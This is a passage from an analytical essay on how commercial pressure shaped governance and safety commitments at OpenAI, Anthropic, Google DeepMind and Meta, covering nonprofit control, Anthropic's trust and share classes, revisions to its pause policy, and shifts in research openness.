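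Twelve former employees made a different case in a brief supporting Musk's challenge, saying they had joined because a nonprofit was in charge. One of them, Todor Markov, concluded that the Charter had served as a "smokescreen" to attract and keep idealistic people. Another former employee told Obsolete that if a charity existed to make nuclear technology benefit humanity and controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943, no price would justify selling. This argument is hard to answer if AGI is as important as OpenAI believes. The attorneys general partly accepted it, because they let the nonprofit trade away profits but not its power over directors.

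The jury did not rule on any of this. In May 2026, nine jurors in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict is therefore not evidence that OpenAI kept its promises. A finding that a suit was filed too late normally means that the plaintiff knew, or should have known, the relevant facts years earlier. That is more consistent with the documents from 2016 to 2019 than with an account in which the drift began with ChatGPT.

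### A very rich charity

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in stock and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation had begun the year with about $14 million on hand. During 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) also reports the $41 million total.

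The ratio is unfair to the Foundation, which received its stock in late October and cannot easily spend shares in a private company. Giving also rose fivefold from 2024, when OpenAI's filing recorded about $7.6 million in grants. In March 2026 the Foundation promised at least $1 billion within a year and named its first senior staff, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba (Fortune, 2026). By December it had approved that amount and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

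A billion dollars is only 0.6% of the Foundation's assets. A private foundation would have to spend about 5%, or more than $8 billion, but Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation is legally still a public charity despite its name, so the rule does not apply.

Taylor answers that the Foundation grows richer as the company succeeds. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) compares the OpenAI Foundation with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish maker of the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. Both charities control far more of their companies than they own. Novo's foundation owns a little over a quarter of the drug company's shares but holds about three-quarters of the votes.

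Critics told the Chronicle that Novo's Danish foundation, unlike OpenAI's, has a fully independent board, operates openly and makes large, predictable grants. The contrast in grants is fair, but the critics overstate the board's independence, because in late 2025 the foundation's chair also became chair of the company. A more basic difference is that Novo's foundation had made grants for decades before its breakout product arrived, whereas OpenAI's acquired its fortune and most of its staff after ChatGPT.

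### The postponed share sale

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. In September, Altman told Fortune that the listing would not happen that year. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

The stated reason may be sincere, but OpenAI gave up little by delaying. Altman said the company felt no pressure to list, and it had raised $122 billion six months earlier. Selling shares soon after an embarrassing security incident might also have meant a lower price. Disappointing sales do not explain the decision, because annualized revenue had grown 20% between June and July, but they could explain a longer wait. EconoTimes reported that annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, with the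 quarter running nearly 20% below internal projections.

A listing would also let the Foundation sell shares and build an endowment that does not depend on one company, as Raspberry Pi's charity could. Unlike that charity, the Foundation could do so without losing its say over directors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers will survive the listing.

### The five questions

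| Question | Openness | Safety | Nonprofit control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did OpenAI write the norm down? | Founding statement and early website; nobody could enforce it | Charter and safety frameworks; partly enforceable since 2025 | Company rules and investors' contracts, then the 2025 agreements |
| When did the money arrive? | Investors in 2019, ChatGPT's revenue from 2023 | The same | The same |
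| When did conduct change? | From 2019, most sharply in 2023 | Mostly after ChatGPT | In November 2023, then in 2025 |
| What else could explain it? | Fear of misuse; the cost of computing; rivals | Rivals; ordinary turnover of staff | A badly explained dismissal |
| Did it face a costly test? | GPT-4, and it failed | The computing pledge, which probably failed; two delays of unknown cost; a short pause in 2026 | Altman's dismissal, and it failed |

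OpenAI had begun to retreat from openness before it depended on any product, and the cost of computing explains the timing better than ChatGPT does. ChatGPT more plausibly weakened the safety norm and the nonprofit's control, since the computing shortage, the valuable employee shares and the investors' ultimatums all grew with it. Even there, competition is hard to rule out as a cause. Google and Anthropic released competing chatbots within months of ChatGPT, and a laboratory with no product might have hurried its testing to keep up. A rival with the same costs and customers but different safeguards would be a better comparison than OpenAI's own past.

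## Anthropic: the trust, the share classes and the safety policy

Anthropic is the closest available comparison to OpenAI because it has similar costs, customers and rivals but different safeguards. Former OpenAI employees founded it in January 2021. It has no nonprofit parent, but a trust can choose most of its directors. From 2023 it also had a written policy of pausing if its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle.

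The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI has a flaw, because several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over its approach to safety. If Anthropic kept a norm that OpenAI dropped, the founders' convictions might explain the difference better than the trust or the safety policy.

Anthropic publishes safety research but never promised to release its models, so it had little commitment to openness to abandon. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Amazon and Google committed billions of dollars in 2023. Anthropic's breakout product, the programming tool Claude Code, came in 2025. Annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of that year to about $14 billion in February 2026, and Mowshowitz puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $16.8 billion.

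### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of stock, Class T, with the right to elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust is a purpose trust, meaning its trustees serve a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. The public therefore cannot sue them for neglecting that aim, but the company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust's terms.

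The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Before choosing a successor, they must notify the board's nominating committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, which is allowed because the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's rule that such committees be independent, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

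Only one of the original five trustees remains, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left Anthropic's trust in 2024. In October 2026 the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and the list of trustees supports that view.

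The trust's power over the board grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a right to choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The trustees were slow to use that right.

| Date | Seats the trust could fill | Directors it had chosen |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | 1 |
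| May 2025 | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| April 2026 | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| Early October 2026 | 4 of 7 | 3 |

The trust took about 17 months to choose the board majority it was entitled to. It lost that majority about five weeks later, when Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, resigned in May 2026, presumably over a conflict of interest. His seat was still vacant on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, breaking ties.

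Directors without conflicts may be hard to find in an industry where every large company is a customer, supplier or rival. But the seat stayed empty while Anthropic rewrote its charter and prepared to give its founders a controlling vote, when an outside majority would have mattered most.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic set out its classes of stock in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

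| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
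| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |

In the general vote, shareholders decide on resolutions and elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors buy Class A shares, and Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of these votes.

Class F is new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes and wanted protection from outside shareholders. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, names the seven as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They can name confidential, ranked successors. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three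 of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board would then adopt an old defence against takeovers by splitting into three groups with staggered three-year terms.

This structure largely blocks the takeover that Hart and Zingales call amoral drift. A bidder could buy every Class A share and still have only 49.9% of the vote. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the problem with Twitter, whose directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's high offer even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other interests, and Anthropic's founders could refuse such an offer by themselves.

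But the founders, unlike the trustees, also have a great deal of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would still leave each with more than $4 billion.

Anthropic's suppliers hold Class N stock, which carries no vote. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, and seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, also bought $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering. Zinner points out that suppliers have contractual rights separate from their shares, covering late rent and when Anthropic may draw on promised financing. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to press Anthropic on policy, but Pfeffer and Salancik would expect managers to anticipate a supplier's wishes without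 being told.

Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together these would cover about three and a half years of payments at the coming year's rate. Anthropic could probably survive a six-month pause in sales, but a longer one would make the later commitments very hard to meet.

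### Voting on a contested launch

If Anthropic's safety staff wanted to hold back a finished model for three months and its chief executive wanted to sell it now, someone would first have to bring the question to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring anyone to do so. The trustees could not make the decision themselves, because the prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

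If the question does reach the board, one seat can change the result.

| Situation | Vote for delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled, and the trust's four directors want the delay | 4–3 | Delay |
| One of the trust's seats empty, and everybody else votes the same way | 3–3 | Launch, because the chief executive breaks the tie |
| All seats filled, but one of the trust's directors prefers to launch | 3–4 | Launch, unless the trustees replace that director in time |

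The charter in force before the listing contained the tie-break. Zinner adds that filling one of the trust's four seats now requires an extra approval. If that approval must come from the founders or their directors, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats on their own.

Shareholders could propose a resolution asking for the delay, but if the founders opposed it, it would fail by 50.1% to 49.9% even with every Class A vote in favor. Four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share, and together those four would own less than 6% of the company.

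If no majority of founders agrees, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favour the delay, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes support it, the resolution passes with 60% of the whole vote. So public investors can affect the result only when the founders are divided, and such resolutions are usually advisory.

### Who can remove the trust

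Critics have long suspected that stockholders could get rid of the trust if it became inconvenient. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reported that changing the charter's provisions on the trust required a large stockholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that meant six directors, so any two could have blocked a change.

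The most commonly cited stockholder majority is 85%. Longterm Wiki (2026), a machine-checked reference site, records that figure for the period from November 2025, but as one of two routes. The other relied on the holders of 75% of the founders' own voting stock, so the founders' support counted for far more than their share of the company even before Class F existed.

The 85% figure is a poor guide to the listed company. loops examined the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found no provision for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. In late October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation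 of a Wall Street Journal report, also described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

The prospectus then added the founders' share and the employees' Class E votes, which are the basis for Mowshowitz's view that insiders can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker stresses that changing the structure is very difficult and requires several parties to agree. Both can be right, since founders and employees may be separate parties who usually agree.

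If Mowshowitz is right, the new arrangement takes power from outside investors, whose votes would have been needed for an 85% majority, and gives it to insiders. This would protect the trust from Wall Street but not from the company. It would also give a say to employees with valuable shares, whom the *Harvard Law Review* chapter on amoral drift described as the greatest threat. In a repeat of OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, staff who wanted to overrule the guardians could vote instead of threatening to resign.

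Anthropic has reasonable arguments for keeping a way around the trust. It says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and trustees whom nobody can remove could do the job badly for years. Anthropic also calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and seven people who built a company around safety may well protect it better than a former central banker would. Frazier describes the choice of trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the people involved, and relying on the founders is a similar gamble. But the founders are in charge, and a safeguard is supposed to work when the people in charge are tempted to break the norm.

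### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes, and required stronger protections at each level. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company's models outpaced those protections. A longtime critic recalled employees saying, more than a dozen times, that the policy tied the company to a mast, as Ulysses's crew tied him so that he could hear the sirens safely.

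Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it promised to pause under certain conditions, and no model was close to meeting them. The company had more to lose by pausing as it grew, and it revised the promise several times.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Broader descriptions of dangerous abilities replace fixed tests, and up to six months may pass between full evaluations instead of three |
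| May 2025 | The third safety level no longer requires protection against certain insiders stealing a model; about a week later Anthropic applies that level to Claude Opus 4 |
| February 2026 | The promise to pause alone goes; Anthropic commits to safety roadmaps, regular risk reports and some outside review |

In 2025, the policy led Anthropic to add filters and tighten security for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help somebody make a biological weapon. The filters used computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions, but the model still launched. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt noticed that Anthropic had relaxed the security standard just before having to meet it, which makes the episode a weaker test of the policy than it first appears.

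Under the 2026 version of its safety policy, Anthropic would consider delaying development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a founder and the company's chief scientist, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic also argued that scientists still could not measure the risks clearly, and that some of the strongest protections required government action.

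Kaplan's argument has some force. If Anthropic paused for a year, its customers would probably move to rivals, and the most careful developers might lose their influence. But this was just as true in 2023, when OpenAI had already released GPT-4. By 2026, Anthropic had more to lose from a pause, and other developers were less likely to join one. Anthropic had hoped that rivals would copy its policy and that legislators would then make it compulsory. Several rivals published similar policies, but Congress passed no such law.

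The order of events fits both explanations. Anthropic dropped the promise after its revenue had grown about fourteenfold, in the same month that it raised $30 billion. By then it was also clear that nobody else would pause with it. Ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements in response to rivals' conduct, which suggests that competition mattered. But revenue and competition are hard to separate, because a laboratory that sells little has little business to lose to rivals.

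Anthropic announced the new terms and had not secretly broken the old ones, so this was an open revision rather than drift that the public discovered afterwards. The larger problem was that the board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, and no outsider could enforce it. Redis's 2018 promise to keep its software open was similarly weak, and lasted only until the company wanted to break it. The trust could have objected to Anthropic's change but did not do so publicly.

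Anthropic has taken a similar position with investors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will accept evaluators working inside it but will not slow its development unless the whole industry does. He also thinks the company plays down both the dangers and its own willingness to pay for safety. A promise to slow down only when rivals do is easy to keep, because the company would not fall behind them. Nobody could learn whether Anthropic meant it until its rivals agreed to slow down.

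### The dispute with the Pentagon

The same week it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic kept a different safety norm at considerable risk. The Pentagon, which in 2025 had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, now wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

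Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, but Dario Amodei refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally aimed at suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

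This refusal is the strongest evidence in Anthropic's record that it will accept losses to keep a safety norm. Parallax's anonymous essay *The Trust* rightly notes that the norm was narrow. Anthropic had no objection to military work in general, and Claude was already in use on classified networks. The refusal also brought benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps that weekend, and many AI researchers admired the decision, which must have helped with recruiting. But Amodei could not have counted on any of that, or on winning in court, when the deadline passed.

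The episode provides much less evidence about the trust. The founders who ran the company made the decision, and the trustees played no visible part. The limits were also in a signed contract, which gave Anthropic the right to enforce them against the Pentagon. An executive team with different views could have quickly given up that right, and the trust's only remedy would have been to replace directors afterwards.

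### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Epoch AI concluded from public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was a real advance at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

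Anthropic showed the model to outsiders who could reduce the danger and delayed its own product, as a laboratory with a real safety concern would. The sacrifice was fairly small, however, because the restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Chips were also scarce, so Anthropic might have struggled to serve every customer in April, and restricting a model effectively advertises its power. Given the danger Epoch describes, caution is still the most likely main reason for the restriction.

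### Who measures the public benefit

Anthropic decides for itself how to measure whether it benefits humanity. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance that purpose against profit, but experts told ABC News that the rules give it wide leeway. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five aims, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. The report's examples of progress include faster reports on an Ebola outbreak and more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found with Claude. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith.

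The company plans to publish the report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires, and the trust contributes a closing commentary. But most of the achievements in the report are also good for business, and a company with no safety norm would list them too. A list of launches that Anthropic delayed or cancelled, with the revenue it gave up, would be better evidence, though outsiders would need some way to check it.

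In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg puts this at 846.8 million shares, which were worth about $75 billion on 20 November. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value grows by half above a set baseline. The shares carry no general vote, and Anthropic owns the fund outright. The fund can give money away but, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, cannot restrain the company.

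### Tests still to come

The vacant board seat is the easiest test of whether the trustees' majority matters. It will matter little if they leave the seat empty for another year or fill it with somebody who has business ties to Anthropic. Publishing the trust agreement would let outsiders see who can dismiss the trustees, and would have almost no downside for the company.

A bad quarter will be a harder test. Anthropic has never had to report falling revenue to public shareholders, and its employees have never held publicly traded shares. Public shareholders cannot remove the founders, but a lower share price would make it harder to pay staff in stock. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, asked whether companies like Anthropic will rethink their models' restrictions if Chinese competitors offer models that answer anything. Anthropic could loosen many such restrictions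 without amending any charter or policy.

The best test of the trust would be a launch that its directors opposed and the founders wanted. No such case is publicly known. If the founders and trustees continue to agree, nobody may learn until the founders leave whether the trust would withstand such a conflict. The trust's directors would then hold a board majority with no controlling founders, and the company would depend on a group of trustees that had been choosing its own successors.

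## Google DeepMind and Meta: AI laboratories owned by profitable companies

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories never needed a breakout product, because their owners already made large profits from advertising. This makes it easier to separate the effects of a laboratory's own commercial success from the effects of a rival's, which are hard to distinguish at OpenAI and Anthropic. For Google and Meta, the change came from a rival's success, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. As at Xerox, though, each parent's existing business also affected which research it was willing to share.

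### The conditions of the 2014 sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million, and the founders' conditions included an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Google never published the terms or named the board's members. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that the two sides had signed an agreement giving the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. That would have been a strong safeguard, but it covered a technology that did not exist, and no outsider could check or enforce it.

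The founders also wanted legal independence. According to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, cited in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion toward a separation, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that the options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Google called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives was then to review DeepMind's work, so Google would be overseeing itself.

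DeepMind was in a weak position to insist. It lost about £477 million in 2019, so Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered less than two years of losses. That year, Google's parent company, Alphabet, also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind has made a profit since 2020, but Sifted reports that this came largely from selling services to other parts of Alphabet. Alphabet was therefore its owner, lender and main customer, which is close to complete dependence in Pfeffer and Salancik's theory.

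The talks failed 19 months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT was not the reason DeepMind stayed under Google's control, though it can help explain how Google then used that control.

### Google after ChatGPT

Google reacted quickly. In January 2023 the New York Times described a company presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept when releasing AI. At about the same time, Hassabis was urging the industry to be more careful. The Washington Post reported that in February Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff they could publish papers only after the company had turned the work into products. In April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as the company's latest move to avoid falling behind, in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*.

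In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to the excerpts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers had published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, which threatened Google.

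The six-month wait suggests a commercial motive, because a commercial lead may be worth very little after six months, while a dangerous method is usually still dangerous. A delay can still give defenders time to prepare, as OpenAI hoped when it held back GPT-2. Human Genome Sciences had the same six months to examine TIGR's data before publication. DeepMind told the Financial Times that its teams could still publish, and Google's safety research did continue. In *Responsible AI*, a February 2025 post, Google counted more than 300 papers on responsibility and safety. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reported that the head of a start-up that builds tools for reading research feared the restrictions would harm innovation.

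Google also fell short of a written safety promise. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, it agreed to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. A simplified six-page card followed three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025), and British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. Google said the first release had been experimental, though anyone could use the model during those three weeks.

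Google lost its lead despite hurrying. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that the next Gemini model was months late, partly because of low morale, and that several leading researchers had gone to competitors. Dean left with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, with Google as an investor and supplier of computing. Dean said the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which implies that he found this harder at Google.

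### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, became less open over the same years, but ChatGPT probably had little to do with it.

| Date | What DeepMind released | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | AlphaFold 2's paper and code | Open licence for the code; the model's parameters were for noncommercial use until January 2022 |
| July 2021 | About 350,000 predicted structures | Free to everybody, including companies |
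| July 2022 | More than 200 million structures | The same |
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3's paper, without code | Noncommercial use through a website, with a daily limit |
| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3's code | Noncommercial; academics apply for the parameters |

In 2021 Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company led by Hassabis. When AlphaFold 3 appeared without code, many scientists complained that they could not check the results. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind answered that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to develop drugs commercially. In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a more accurate system and kept it private.

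In this case, a business inside the parent company explains the change better than an outside rival does. Competition may even have encouraged DeepMind to release its code in 2021. A University of Washington team described a similar program, RoseTTAFold, that June, and within days Hassabis confirmed that AlphaFold 2's code would be open. DeepMind's rivals were academics who gained from publishing, so it would have gained little by keeping the code closed.

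### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 Google staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised in its AI principles not to build weapons or certain kinds of surveillance (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025). On 4 February 2025 it replaced those principles with a version that omits the promise (Fortune, 2025).

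Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, gave two reasons for the change in the February 2025 post. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that democracies should lead in the global competition over it. They promised to weigh each project's benefits against its risks and to respect international law. Those considerations are real, but the company's case-by-case judgment is a much weaker constraint than a list of things it will not do. The competition they described was between countries, and though ChatGPT may have made it feel more urgent, Google did not present the change as a response to OpenAI.

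On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements to provide AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). About 600 employees had reportedly opposed the deal. Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (2026) reports that a DeepMind safety researcher resigned, saying the deal lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, left in October over military contracts. A commentary, *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind in 2014 on the condition that it would never do such work. Neither Google nor DeepMind's leaders publicly invoked that condition, if it still existed.

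Anthropic had refused similar terms two months earlier. Google could have afforded to lose the money much more easily than Anthropic, since Alphabet's revenue in 2024 was $350 billion. But Google had more at stake with the government than one contract, including its cloud business and its antitrust appeal over search. No public document shows that either affected the decision, but a laboratory inside a large company takes on its owner's reasons to please a government.

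### Meta's open research

Facebook, now Meta, founded its AI research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who has said that open research was a condition of his taking the job. FAIR published its papers and released a lot of code. In 2022 Meta transferred PyTorch, its widely used software for building AI models, to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. The same kind of transfer protected NATS, and Meta can no longer close PyTorch by itself.

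Meta responded to ChatGPT by becoming more open with its language models. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them online within about a week. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. Its licence was not open source, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission.

Mark Zuckerberg explained in a July 2024 letter why Meta gave its models away. Meta did not make its money by selling access to them, so releasing them cost it little revenue. It also did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as its apps depended on Apple's phones, and it expected outside developers to improve the models. Jack Morton had made much the same case for sharing the transistor. The business argument is sound, but only while Meta's business stays in this position.

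Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Joelle Pineau, who had led FAIR, had just left. Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October, some of them at FAIR, and LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company.

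Meta also changed its policy on releasing models. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer, though he said Meta might stop releasing its models openly if they became dangerous enough. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 the new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, without the weights, and Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Because Zuckerberg announced the change before Meta acted on it, it is closer to a public revision of policy than to drift.

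### A rival's product or the parent's own

Google and Meta faced the same rival in the same month, but Google published less while Meta gave away its models. Competition therefore doesn't push every laboratory toward secrecy. The two companies probably responded differently because they had different things to protect. A chatbot that answers questions could take users from Google's search engine, while Meta's advertising depended on people looking at their friends' posts. Google also considered itself the leader in AI research, with discoveries worth hiding. Meta was behind in language models and could weaken the companies ahead of it by releasing a free model.

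| Change | Timing | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Google refuses DeepMind independence | 19 months before ChatGPT | The parent's wish to keep control |
| Merger with Google Brain; papers wait for products | Within five months of ChatGPT | A rival's product |
| Meta opens its models to commercial use | Eight months after | A rival's product, with the opposite result |
| AlphaFold 3 appears without code | 18 months after | Alphabet's own drug business |
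| Google drops its weapons pledge | 26 months after | Governments as customers; rivalry between countries |
| Meta stops promising open models | 32 months after | Falling behind; possibly safety |

The older cases rarely allow this comparison. Xerox lost its dominance in copiers at about the time PARC was asking it to sell computers, and AT&T lost its monopoly and gained competitors on the same day.

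Even Google's case does not fully separate the effect of competition from the effect of commercial value. Google learned from ChatGPT both that it had a competitor and how much its own research was worth. In Aghion and colleagues' model, ChatGPT raised the value of the next stage, Π, so Google would have had a reason to direct its scientists more closely even if OpenAI had then disappeared. But Google applied its embargo to generative AI in particular and described the merger as a way to speed up, which suggests that competition mattered more.

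### What bound the parents

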